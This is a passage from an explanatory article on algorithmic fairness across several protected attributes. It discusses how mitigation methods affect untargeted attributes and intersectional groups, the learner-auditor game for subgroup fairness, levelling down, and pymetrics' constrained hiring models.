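| Prejudice remover | Penalises dependence between attribute and prediction | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| META | Trains the model under a fairness constraint | 81.7% | 69.2% |
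| Reject-option classification | Changes borderline decisions | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds artificial cases to balance the training data | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Average | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

Even if a method had no effect on the other attribute, random variation would widen the gap in about half of the scenarios, so the average of 57.5% is less bad than it sounds. Reweighting, at 49.2%, appears to have no effect on the other attribute.

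The last column is more informative because it counts only changes that are statistically significant and large by Cliff's delta. A widening is large if, among all possible pairs of a run with the method and a run without it, the run with the method has the wider gap in at least 71%. Such a change is large relative to the variation between runs, but not necessarily in percentage points. If the gap has a standard deviation of one point between runs, a widening of 0.8 points is enough.

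By this stricter count, five methods account for 89% of the large harmful effects: adversarial training, prejudice remover, META, reject-option classification and Fair-SMOTE. The other six cause such effects in under 6% of scenarios on average.

Reject-option classification shows how the harm arises. It changes only predictions near the threshold, giving favourable decisions to members of the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that when the method is used to reduce sex bias, the people near the threshold are often non-white men and white women, because each group has one advantaged attribute and one disadvantaged one. The method therefore rejects more non-white men and approves more white women.

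Suppose that in the running example the only borderline cases are ten non-white men whom the bank approves and ten white women whom it rejects:

| | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 20 points | 10 points |
| After | 50% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10 points | 20 points |

The gender gap halves and the race gap doubles. White men and non-white women, who are furthest apart, are still separated by 30 points.

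Fair-SMOTE does harm in a different way, by adding artificial people until each combination of sex and label is equally common. In the running example, most of the women who repay are white, so if the artificial women have the same racial mix as the real ones, the race gap in the training labels grows from 10 to almost 12 points.

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, ran a similar experiment on the same five datasets, with six kinds of model and seven methods. Fair-SMOTE again did badly. It and FairGenerate, which also adds artificial cases, roughly doubled the statistical parity gap on the untargeted attribute. Such harm is common but avoidable, since the other five methods changed the untargeted attribute's gaps by less than 4% on average while reducing the average odds gap on the targeted attribute by 10% to 58%.

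Two of those five methods are versions of Correlation Tuning, which Xiao and colleagues designed themselves. It changes the recorded sex or race of some people in the training data. In the running example, the bank would relabel as women 31 of the 90 men who repay, which gives both sexes a repayment rate of about 35%. Their recorded race and repayment don't change, so the relationship between race and repayment in the data stays the same.

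A method can have an average effect near zero and cause harm in some scenarios, because a gap that widens in those scenarios may narrow in others. FairMask is one of the five methods with little average effect, but in the earlier experiment it widened the other gap with a large effect in 18% of scenarios.

### Does overlap between the attributes predict the harm?

If every man in a dataset were white and every woman non-white, closing the gender gap would also close the race gap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore expected less harm where the advantaged groups overlap more. They measured overlap by the correlation between the two attributes, which is positive when people who are advantaged on one tend to be advantaged on the other:

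| Dataset | Correlation between attributes | Other gap widened, in each of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.069 | 84.1% and 76.5% |
| Medical survey 2016 | −0.016 | 48.5% and 51.5% |
| Medical survey 2015 | −0.015 | 74.2% and 64.4% |
| COMPAS | 0.068 | 40.9% and 33.3% |
| Adult | 0.101 | 44.7% and 56.8% |

Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between overlap and harm is −0.64, statistically significant at the 5% level. But the two tasks from each dataset have the same overlap, so there are only five independent values. Averaging the harm within each dataset gives a correlation of −0.5, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 45% of the time. Without Default, the correlation across the remaining eight tasks is only −0.29.

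The two medical surveys have almost identical overlaps, but the other gap widened in 69% of scenarios for 2015 and 50% for 2016, so something besides overlap must matter. The overlaps are also all close to zero, since even a correlation of 0.10 means that one attribute explains only 1% of the variation in the other. The hypothesis is plausible, and certain to hold when the attributes coincide, but these data cannot show how much a moderate overlap protects. The choice of method predicts the risk much better than overlap does.

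### Images and language models

Similar side effects occur in image classification. *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting smiles in CelebA photographs, in which reducing gender bias lowered the statistical parity gap between genders by 18.9 points but raised the gap between age groups by 3.3 points.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models from 2023 and 2024 to give unbiased answers to questions about gender. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about race, religion, age and other attributes. Overall accuracy rose on every attribute. But when the text did not contain the answer and the right choice was "unknown", all three models became less accurate on questions about physical appearance, and one also did worse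 on sexual orientation and disability. The paper did not report a decline for race. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also found that reducing one bias in a language model had both good and bad side effects.

The decline did not show in the gender experiment's overall scores because accuracy improved so much on questions whose text did contain the answer. Some of that improvement was unrelated to bias, because the oldest model often failed to reply in the required format before the training and failed less often afterwards.

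### Both attributes targeted

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also applied each method to both attributes at once, in 60 scenarios per method, and measured the largest gap between intersectional groups. In the table, "parity gap" means the statistical parity gap between these groups. The last two columns show the relative change in performance when a method targets one attribute and when it targets both.

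| Method | Intersectional fairness improved | Change in parity gap | Accuracy: one, both | F1: one, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 98.3% | −4.1 points | −0.1%, −0.4% | −1.0%, −2.9% |
| FairMask | 93.3% | −3.4 | −0.2%, −0.4% | +0.2%, −0.2% |
| Reweighting | 90.0% | −3.0 | −0.2%, −0.2% | −0.3%, +0.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | 85.0% | −3.8 | −1.7%, −1.6% | −2.8%, −2.1% |
| Prejudice remover | 75.0% | −5.6 | −0.4%, −1.6% | −3.4%, −10.4% |
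| Disparate impact remover | 68.3% | −2.6 | −0.5%, −0.9% | −2.0%, −3.6% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 61.7% | −0.6 | −1.3%, −0.6% | −4.6%, −2.2% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 56.7% | −0.4 | −5.4%, −5.4% | +1.8%, +1.5% |
| Adversarial training | 36.7% | −0.4 | +0.3%, 0.0% | +1.3%, +0.3% |
| META | 28.3% | +19.2 | −7.4%, −9.4% | +0.3%, −1.4% |
| Reject-option classification | 6.7% | +10.4 | −6.7%, −6.1% | +1.3%, +1.7% |
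| Average | | +0.5 | −2.1%, −2.4% | −0.8%, −1.7% |

Adding the second attribute reduces F1 much more than accuracy (see the background section), so Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not report accuracy alone. That advice is sound, but the average losses in accuracy and F1 don't describe a typical method. META, reject-option classification and Fair-SMOTE account for almost 80% of the accuracy lost with both attributes. The other eight lost an average of 0.4 points of accuracy with one attribute and 0.6 with two.

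The F1 loss doubles mostly because of prejudice remover. Among the other methods, the average loss rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. With both attributes, prejudice remover reduced accuracy by only 1.6% but F1 by 10.4%. Precision rose and recall fell, which suggests that the classifier gave the less common label to fewer people. Judged only by accuracy and parity gap, prejudice remover would have seemed one of the best methods.

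FairMask hides information about each attribute it targets, so its small accuracy loss doubles when a second attribute is added. Reweighting leaves every recorded value unchanged and loses no more accuracy with two attributes than with one.

The small average loss of accuracy also doesn't measure how much accuracy a fair classifier would lose, because most of the disparity remained. Averaged over all eleven methods, the intersectional parity gap grew by half a point. Even the three methods that improved fairness most consistently removed only 20% to 29% of the gap. These experiments therefore hardly test the result from an earlier section that, in theory, a second constraint can be added without losing more accuracy.

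Kennedy and colleagues applied the reductions method to the combined groups in their Irish healthcare data, which removed much more disparity but lost more performance. The ratio of a group's selection rate to that of older white men rose from 0.33 to 0.99 for older Asian men and from 0.78 to 1.00 for older Black women. The average F1 fell by 7%. The method also overcorrected for white men under 65, whose selection rate ended up 17% above that of older white men. Kennedy and colleagues did not constrain race or gender alone, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from combining the attributes.

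The later experiment by Xiao and colleagues agrees closely with the earlier one on intersectional fairness. In both, FairMask reduced the intersectional parity gap by an average of 3.4 points. The best new method, a version of Correlation Tuning, reduced the gap by 7.5 points, or about half.

### Comparison with deliberately degraded classifiers

A fairness method that loses a little accuracy is only useful if a cruder approach would lose more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked this with Fairea, which overwrites a growing share of the original classifier's decisions with the more common label. If that label is unfavourable, overwriting half of the decisions at random halves every group's selection rate, and therefore every gap between groups. Overwriting all of them closes the gaps. These degraded classifiers form a baseline, which a fairness method beats if it improves both fairness and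 performance, or loses less performance than an equally fair degraded classifier.

The eleven methods beat the baseline in 52.4% of cases on average. MAAT did best at 81.2%, followed by FairMask at 80.6% and reweighting at 76.9%, while the worst method beat it in 9.0%. Reweighting improved both intersectional fairness and performance in 40% of cases. On average, the eleven methods made both fairness and performance worse in 18.4% of cases.

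The results were best on COMPAS, where the two labels are almost equally common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to balanced data being easier to classify. The baseline may also contribute. In the 2015 medical survey, the original classifiers are about 86% accurate, and a classifier that gives everybody the more common label is 83% accurate. A method that loses more than three points of accuracy there is less accurate than giving everybody that label.

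### Which groups gain and which lose

A smaller intersectional gap does not show whether the worst-off group gained or the best-off group lost. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked at each group separately. They applied seven methods to both attributes of three datasets, with four kinds of model, which makes 84 cases. They ranked the four intersectional groups by their share of favourable labels and counted the significant changes:

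| Group's share of favourable labels | Selection rate: rose, fell | True positive rate: rose, fell | False positive rate: rose, fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 15, 41 | 16, 39 | 16, 34 |
| Second | 23, 25 | 19, 23 | 21, 22 |
| Third | 38, 12 | 35, 12 | 31, 11 |
| Lowest | 57, 4 | 43, 4 | 55, 5 |

The lowest group usually gained, so the methods did not simply level down, as methods had in earlier studies of images and text. But the group's false positive rate rose more often than its true positive rate, so many of the additional favourable decisions went to people with unfavourable labels. Adversarial training was the least reliable method for this group, raising its selection rate in four of twelve tasks and lowering it in three.

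Chen, Li and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum because the highest group tends to lose when the lowest gains. But the gains and losses do not cancel exactly. MirrorFair, which combines the original model with one trained on data where everyone's protected attributes are reversed, raised the overall selection rate by an average of 6.4 points.

A variant applied MirrorFair only to the two lower groups and left decisions about the two higher groups unchanged. The lower groups did as well as before, the higher groups did better, and accuracy was similar in nine of the twelve tasks. The overall selection rate rose by 8.1 points instead of 6.4, but the parity gap was significantly larger than with ordinary MirrorFair in half of the tasks. A bank with a fixed budget for loans might not be able to approve the extra applicants, and in the United States it would face the legal objection to treating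 people differently by gender or race.

### The four conditions side by side

A developer can see these effects by training the same classifier four times and reporting the same five numbers each time. The table gives these numbers for the earlier example with uncertain predictions, using statistical parity as the constraint. When several decisions are equally good candidates for change, the bank divides the changes evenly between the groups.

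| | No constraint | Gender only | Race only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | 20 points | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Race gap | 10 points | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest gap between the four groups | 30 points | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The race gap in the "gender only" column shows how the gender constraint affects fairness by race. Adding the race constraint lowers accuracy by 2 points here, the difference between "gender only" and "both". A developer who trained only the unconstrained and fully constrained versions would know that the two constraints together lower accuracy by 4 points, but not how much of the loss comes from each. The intersectional gap belongs in the table even when it is not constrained, because it can still be large when both per-attribute constraints are satisfied.

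Wang and Yang (2025) nearly complete such a table with real data in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*. They predicted which of 10,673 patients would fail to complete treatment for substance use, and compared adversarial training, the reductions method and their own method, which first trains a logistic regression classifier for performance, then adjusts it to reduce the gaps. Each gap below is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. Accuracy and F1 are calculated here from the reported error rates and the 14.3% of patients who did not complete treatment.

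| Method | Constraint | Race gap | Sex gap | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.1 points | 5.7 points | 79.9% | 0.54 |
| Adversarial | Race | 4.0 | 6.5 | 80.1% | 0.53 |
| | Sex | 6.1 | 3.9 | 81.0% | 0.54 |
| | Both | 4.0 | 4.6 | 80.6% | 0.54 |
| Reductions | Race | 2.1 | 5.9 | 78.8% | 0.51 |
| | Sex | 5.8 | 2.1 | 79.3% | 0.52 |
| | Both | 2.6 | 3.2 | 77.4% | 0.50 |
| Wang and Yang's | Race | 2.3 | 6.1 | 80.3% | 0.54 |
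| | Sex | 6.0 | 2.6 | 80.9% | 0.54 |
| | Both | 2.7 | 3.5 | 81.2% | 0.54 |

All six classifiers constrained on one attribute had a wider gap on the other attribute than the unconstrained classifier did. All three constrained on both attributes had narrower gaps on both, though usually not as narrow as when that attribute alone was constrained. These results are consistent with the risk that Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe in targeting one attribute, and they suggest that the same method can avoid the harm if the developer targets both.

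The order of the constraints also affected the gaps. When Wang and Yang's method corrected race first and sex second, the race gap was 2.5 points and the sex gap was 3.8. In the opposite order, the race gap was 3.7 points and the sex gap was 2.9. Correcting both at once gave results in between.

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in this experiment, because a classifier that predicted every patient would complete treatment would be 86% accurate. Wang and Yang's method was more accurate with both constraints than with neither because it predicted fewer failures to complete treatment, but it also identified fewer of the patients who would not complete it, 77% instead of 81%. Both constraints together clearly lowered F1 only for the reductions method, from 0.54 to 0.50.

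The changes in the gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty. About 37 non-Caucasian patients in the test set did not complete treatment. One more or one fewer correct prediction among them moves the race gap by up to 1.4 points, which is more than any of the increases caused by constraining sex. Wang and Yang averaged five training runs, but that does not make up for so few patients. The consistent direction of the changes suggests an effect, but their sizes are unreliable. Wang and Yang also do not report gaps between intersectional groups, which would have even fewer patients, and neither do Zafar and colleagues in their joint experiment on Adult.

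A useful table therefore needs a confidence interval beside each gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds the interval into a score that compares each group with everyone else and counts only the part of the difference that sampling error cannot explain. A gap of 12 points with a margin of error of 5 gives a score of 7, while the same gap with a margin of 15 gives zero. A score of zero can mean that the classifier is fair or just that the group is small, so the score should appear alongside the ordinary gap.

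The same idea can guide training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduces a penalty that is weak for gaps that could be due to chance and stronger for gaps that the data support well. Ordinary methods don't distinguish between the two, so they may give up accuracy to close gaps that exist only in the training sample.

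## Adding more attributes and smaller groups

Adding attributes produces more false gaps by chance, because each new attribute divides the same people into more and smaller groups. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 intersectional groups. Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 people, and each attribute puts a fifth of them in a minority, independently of the other nine. The group of people in no minority has about 1,070 members. Each group in exactly two minorities has about 67, and each group in exactly five has about one. Only 56 groups are expected to have more than 50 members, and about 420 will be empty.

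In real data, even more of the groups can be empty. The Communities and Crime dataset contains census, police and crime statistics from the 1990s for 1,994 US communities. Kim and colleagues used 18 of its features as protected attributes with two values each, which allows 262,144 groups. Only 1,180 of these occur in the data, and only five contain more than 1% of the communities. In Adult, by contrast, sex, race, age and marital status form 16 groups, and all but two contain more than 1% of the people.

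Foulds and colleagues point out that most applications need only two or three attributes. That means roughly 4 to 32 groups, and there is often enough data for each. A developer with ten attributes could also constrain only the 200 groups defined by one or two attributes. In the invented dataset, the smallest of these would have about 400 members. But just as constraining single attributes can miss unfairness to combinations of two, constraining pairs can miss unfairness to combinations of three. If three attributes each divide the population in half independently, a classifier that accepts everyone with an odd number of minority values selects 50% of every two-attribute group, but it accepts everyone in four of the eight three-attribute groups and nobody in the other four.

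### The learner-auditor game

Kearns and colleagues designed a training method for cases with too many subgroups to list. It is a game between two programs. The learner trains classifiers, and the auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap, usually in false positive rates. The version they used in experiments goes as follows:

1. The learner trains a classifier without constraints.
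2. The auditor finds the subgroup whose false positive rate, averaged over all the classifiers so far, gives the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the auditor sets a penalty for that subgroup.
3. The learner trains a new classifier to minimise its mistakes plus the average of all the penalties so far.
4. The two programs repeat steps 2 and 3, often thousands of times. The final classifier is a mixture that picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

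The penalties change how much each mistake counts. Suppose the auditor finds a subgroup that makes up 10% of the truly negative cases and has too many false positives, and the average penalty on it is 1. A false positive inside the subgroup then counts as 1.9 ordinary mistakes, and one outside it counts as 0.9. A false negative still counts as 1. False positives outside the subgroup count for less because they raise the overall false positive rate, which narrows the gap between that rate and the subgroup's.

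The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues solves the same kind of game but keeps a penalty weight for every group, which is impractical when there are millions of groups. Here the auditor needs to find only one subgroup per round.

At the game's equilibrium, neither program can do better by changing its strategy, and the learner's mixture is the most accurate one that satisfies the constraints. Kearns and colleagues proved that another version of the game gets close to equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the size of the dataset. Even so, their formula gives about 100 million rounds for 1,994 records and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The version described above is much faster in practice, but its only guarantee is that it converges eventually.

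### Why the auditor's search is hard

With gender and race, an auditor only has to check four groups. A computer can easily check the 59,049 combinations that ten attributes allow. Eighteen attributes allow 387 million, and if the attributes are numerical, such as the percentage of residents who are white, the number of possible subgroups has no limit.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to a familiar learning problem, which is to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. Take a classifier that accepts half of all applicants but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them. The weighted gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Someone who guesses "rejected" for members of the subgroup and "accepted" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time. In general, when the classifier accepts half of all applicants,

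accuracy of the guess = 50% + 2 × weighted gap

The subgroup with the largest weighted gap is therefore the one whose membership rule best predicts the decisions.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve this learning problem for every possible dataset, even when the rules are as simple as "Black and female and disabled". By the equivalence, no efficient algorithm can audit every possible dataset either. But logistic regression and other ordinary methods work well on real data for many problems that are just as hard in theory. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so if an ordinary method can predict the decisions from the protected attributes, it has found an unfair subgroup. Kearns and colleagues use linear regression to audit.

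If the search finds nothing, however, the classifier may still be unfair to a subgroup that the regression missed. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested for this on Communities and Crime. They reduced the protected attributes to the percentages of white and Black residents so they could check a grid of 400 subgroups directly. The unconstrained classifier had a weighted gap above 0.02 for 61% of the subgroups, with a maximum of 0.028. After 1,301 rounds of the game, the maximum was below 0.0028. The learner overcorrected in the early rounds. The classifier began with too many false positives for mostly white communities, had too many for mostly Black ones by round 7, and had reversed again by round 13. The final result is reassuring, but a regression is more likely to miss an unfairly treated subgroup when there are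 18 attributes than when there are two.

### The accuracy cost of subgroup fairness

The main experiment on Communities and Crime protected every subgroup that a linear rule on the 18 attributes can define. These attributes include the racial make-up of each community and its police force, and the average income of each racial group. The task was to predict which communities are in the top 30% for violent crime, so a false positive is a lower-crime community that the classifier labels high-crime. The last column shows what each weighted gap means for a subgroup whose lower-crime communities make up 10% of the data.

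| Largest weighted gap | Error rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 (no constraint) | 12% | 26 points |
| Just under 0.005 | 16% | 5 points |
| 0 | 21% | 0 |

Giving up 4 points of accuracy removes about 80% of the unfairness, and removing the rest lowers accuracy by another 5 points. Labeling every community as lower-crime gives an error rate of 30%, so complete subgroup fairness eliminates half of the unconstrained classifier's advantage over that rule. Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the training data, which had 122 features and fewer than 2,000 records, so both errors and gaps would probably be larger for new communities.

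The later study added three datasets and tested whether per-attribute constraints would have been enough. It trained classifiers with a version of the reductions method that constrained each attribute separately, then ran the subgroup auditor on them.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Subgroup unfairness under per-attribute constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Fell, but much less than in the game |
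| Law School (who passes the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | Fell almost as much as in the game |
| Adult (a balanced sample) | 2,021 | 3 | Fell, but much less than in the game |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | Did not fall consistently |

On the Student data, the game removed all measured subgroup unfairness and raised the error rate by about 2 points. The per-attribute constraints raised it by more than 3 points and still left a weighted gap of 0.002. The number of attributes doesn't explain the differences between datasets, since Adult has the fewest and per-attribute constraints left much of its unfairness. On Adult, the game had not converged after 180,000 rounds, though it produced useful classifiers along the way.

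Some of the remaining unfairness may have little to do with intersections. The per-attribute method needs separate groups, so Kearns and colleagues split each attribute at its average. The auditor could place the cut-off anywhere. A classifier could give equal treatment to communities above and below the average share of Black residents but still treat those with a very high share badly. The auditor would count this as subgroup unfairness even though it involves only one attribute.

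### Training with hundreds of groups

Missing records become a further problem at larger scales. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Bias Mitigation with Multiple Fairness Tasks and Multiple Protected Attributes*, studied the images of people in the ImageNet collection, which cover hundreds of protected groups. Fewer than 10% of the training images have labels for the protected attributes. The researchers found that simpler models helped, and reduced bias amplification by 28% compared with ordinary training. Bias amplification is how much a model exaggerates the associations between groups and labels in its training data, so this result does not show how much the error gaps between groups narrowed.

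They also compared methods on 54 tasks with CelebA photographs that used different selections and combinations of attributes. The ranking of the methods varied greatly from task to task, but giving some training cases more weight was consistently competitive. An experiment on a single pair of attributes is therefore weak evidence for choosing a method.

*Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* describes a 2023 method that handles many groups but leaves out their intersections. The researchers excluded them because the number of intersections grows exponentially and very few of their cases had more than one group label. With so few of these labels, a developer can't tell whether an intersectional group is small or poorly recorded.

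Kim and colleagues, who released their method in October 2025, choose which groups to protect before training. Their list contains every single-attribute group, every combination of two attributes, and any full intersectional group with more than a set share of the data. The training is adversarial, with one adversary for the whole list:

1. Each person gets a row of numbers, with +1 for every group on the list that the person belongs to and −1 for every other group.
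2. A set of weights combines each row into a single number, and the adversary predicts that number from the classifier's score.
3. Training adjusts the weights and the adversary to improve the prediction, then adjusts the classifier to make it worse.

Almost all the weight ends up on the group that is easiest to identify from the classifier's scores, so the weights serve the same purpose as the auditor in the learner-auditor game. Because there is only one adversary, going from 16 to 16,384 intersectional groups increased the running time by just 27%.

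A bound that Kim and colleagues prove shows that small groups are a greater obstacle than a long list. It limits how far the true unfairness can exceed the unfairness measured in training. One part of the bound is proportional to

√(log(2 × records × groups on the list) / size of the smallest group)

With 10,000 records, increasing the number of groups from 4 to 1,024 raises this part by only 22%. Shrinking the smallest group from 1,000 people to 10 makes this part ten times larger.

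They adapted the method to equalized odds and compared it with FairICP, another adversarial method, on the Adult dataset with four protected attributes. Both gap columns average the results for true and false positive rates. The first shows the average distance from the overall rate for the worst attribute, and the second shows the largest size-weighted gap for any intersectional group.

| Method | Accuracy | Single-attribute gap | Intersectional gap, weighted |
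|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 0.042 |
| FairICP | 80.4% | 2.4 | 0.009 |
| Kim and colleagues' | 80.4% | 0.8 | 0.003 |

The new method is fairer than FairICP at the same accuracy, but its fairness constraint lowers accuracy by 5.1 points. Always predicting a low income is 76% accurate on Adult, so the constraint removes more than half of the classifier's accuracy gain over that rule.

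In Kim and colleagues' tests of statistical parity, the method did about as well as simpler ones on data with few small groups, and its advantage was clearest on Communities and Crime. Results became fairer for the largest groups whatever the size cut-off for the list, but for medium-sized groups only when the cut-off was low. No cut-off reliably helped the smallest groups, which often gained nothing or did worse than without constraints. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate cut-off, but on Communities and Crime they tuned it to 0.1% of the data, or about two communities, which is far too few to estimate any rate.

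Leaving the single-attribute groups off the list could worsen fairness by single attributes, even when the intersectional score was good, because that score weights gaps by group size.

The choice of groups can decide whether an intervention helps. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on image and text tasks, using groups that ranged from coarse to intersectional, and found that some choices led to worse results than no intervention. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) suggests using both subject knowledge and experiments to choose which attributes to train with, but evaluating the classifier on all of them. Groups too small to constrain during training then still appear in the results.

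### Levelling down

The error rate on Communities and Crime rose from 12% to 21%, but Kearns and colleagues do not report which communities the extra errors affected. The penalties in their game allow the learner to close a gap either by making fewer false positives in the badly treated subgroup or by making more of them everywhere else.

Suppose four groups of equal size have the error rates in the first column below. The other columns show two ways of reducing the largest gap:

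| | No constraint | Levelled down | Worst-off group helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| Non-white men | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| White women | 12% | 20% | 13% |
| Non-white women | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Largest gap | 15 points | 0 | 6 points |
| Overall error rate | 11.75% | 20% | 12.25% |

The levelled-down classifier has no gap between groups, but it makes as many mistakes about non-white women as before and more about everyone else. The last classifier makes a quarter fewer mistakes about non-white women and raises the overall error rate by only half a percentage point, but it would violate a strict parity constraint.

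With four groups, the rise in overall error at least makes levelling down noticeable. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) warns that it is much harder to notice with many groups, because most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group. Suppose there are 32 groups of equal size, with error rates of 5% for the best-off, 20% for the worst-off and 12% for each of the other thirty. Raising the best-off group's rate to 12% shrinks the largest gap from 15 points to 8, but raises the overall error rate by only 0.2 points.

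They compared popular training methods on several datasets and found no consistent improvement over an unconstrained classifier once they took the worst-off group's performance into account. Many methods improved their fairness scores by harming either the best-off group alone or both the best-off and worst-off groups. But in the previous section's experiments on seven methods, the lowest group's selection rate usually rose, so this levelling down is not inevitable.

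Whether equalising error rates can help the worst-off group depends on the classifier. If one simple rule must serve everyone, it may fit the majority best, and changing it can help the minority. But if a flexible classifier is allowed to use gender and race and has enough data, it makes as few errors in every group as the features allow. Equalising the error rates then always means making more errors in the better-off groups, and only better features can reduce the worst-off group's errors.

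### Scores and limits that protect the worst-off

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a score that combines the size of the disparity with the worst-off group's performance. In the form that fits their worked example, it is

α × (worst group's error) + (1 − α) × (1 − best group's error / worst group's error)

A lower score is fairer. At α = 0 only the disparity counts, and at α = 1 only the worst-off group does. (This α is unrelated to the smoothing constant in earlier sections.) Their example compares two classifiers by true positive rate, so the error is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier misses:

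| | Lowest TPR | Highest TPR | ε | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.75 | Score, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 50% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Second classifier | 65% | 95% | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The second classifier is better for both groups, but the first rates better on differential fairness, measured by ε, and on the new score unless α exceeds 0.81. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend α = 0.75 when mistakes harm some groups more than others or when data on disadvantaged groups are unreliable, but the first classifier still scores better at that value. The score also allows levelling down, since at any α below 1 it improves if the best-off group is harmed and the worst-off group's error stays the same. Plotting the score over all values of α is more useful, because the curve shows how much a classifier's apparent fairness depends on ignoring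 the worst-off group.

A limit on each group's error rate is more direct. This is the minimum level of performance that Himmelreich and colleagues defend, written as a training constraint:

error rate of group g ≤ limit, for every group g

With a limit of 15%, only the last classifier in the four-group table passes. A small change to the learner-auditor game could enforce this limit. The auditor would look for the group furthest above it, and the penalty would put more weight on mistakes about that group without reducing the weight on any others, so the learner would no longer benefit from making more mistakes elsewhere.

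A limit on each group's error rate may be impossible to meet, unlike a parity constraint, which a classifier can always satisfy by rejecting everyone. A developer can find the lowest achievable limit by first training the classifier to make the highest group error rate as low as possible. It is also safer to limit false negatives and false positives separately, because rejecting everyone produces a low error rate when few people would repay a loan.

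A stricter rule would not allow any group's error rate to rise above its unconstrained level. This would completely prevent levelling down, but it would also protect the best-off group's existing advantage. For example, it would rule out the last classifier in the table, which raises white men's error rate from 5% to 9%.

### The case for parity

A minimum standard can allow very unequal treatment. At one threshold, the Cognitec face recognition software had false positive rates of 9.9% for Black women and zero for white men, which would meet a limit of 10%. People may reasonably object to the police exposing one group to nearly all of the risk, even if the risk is below some limit.

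Parity also makes more sense when the classifier distributes something scarce. If a bank has money for 140 loans, lowering the selection rate for white men frees loans for non-white women. Levelling down is wasteful when the classifier takes a benefit away from one group and nobody else receives it.

Some of the best-off group's advantage may also come from mistakes in its favour. If a bank approves many men who will default but few women who will, it can equalise the false positive rates by rejecting more of those men, without denying a loan to anyone who would have repaid. A fall in the men's true positive rate is harder to justify, so a developer should check which rate has changed.

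Levelling down can also be defended on political grounds, because an organisation is more likely to fix a bad classifier if its mistakes affect people with influence too. But this justifies levelling down only if the organisation then fixes the classifier, and in the meantime more people suffer from the errors.

A developer can give priority to the worst-off group and still limit inequality. One way is to find the lowest achievable error rate for the worst-off group, allow perhaps one percentage point more, and choose the classifier with the smallest gap between groups within that limit. If the last classifier in the four-group table achieves the lowest possible rate, 15%, this procedure would exclude the levelled-down classifier. However, a developer using it would still choose a classifier with error rates between 12% and 16% over one with rates between 5% and 15%.

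## Checking a constrained classifier in use

A classifier can satisfy its fairness constraints in testing but violate them in use. Some of the best evidence comes from hiring, where one vendor opened its training code to outside auditors and later gave researchers four years of results.

### How pymetrics constrained its models

The vendor, pymetrics, screened job applicants for large employers. Applicants played at least twelve short online games, meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. A model then compared their play with that of people already doing the job. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built each model from three sets of players:

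- the "in group", usually 50 to 100 of the employer's high performers in the role;
- the "out group", a sample of earlier players who stood in for the likely applicants;
- the "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their gender and race, with equal numbers from each group.

The training algorithm learned to tell the in group from the out group without receiving anyone's gender or race. Pymetrics then used the bias group to search combinations of game features for a model that predicted well with little disparity. The chosen model had to have an impact ratio above 0.8 by gender and, separately, by race, with the cut-off at the 50th percentile of scores and again at the 70th. If no model met this standard, pymetrics deployed none.

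This design applied the same rule to every applicant, which avoided the legal problem of group-specific thresholds. But it constrained gender and race separately. If their effects multiply, a model close to both 80% limits selects the worst-off combination of gender and race at only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the best-off combination's rate.

A small error could also have changed the test's result. With 2,000 people in each racial group and selection rates of 40% and 50%, the measured ratio of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.05. The search and the final test used the same bias group, so the chosen model probably looked slightly fairer there than it would on new people.

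### The audit of seven models

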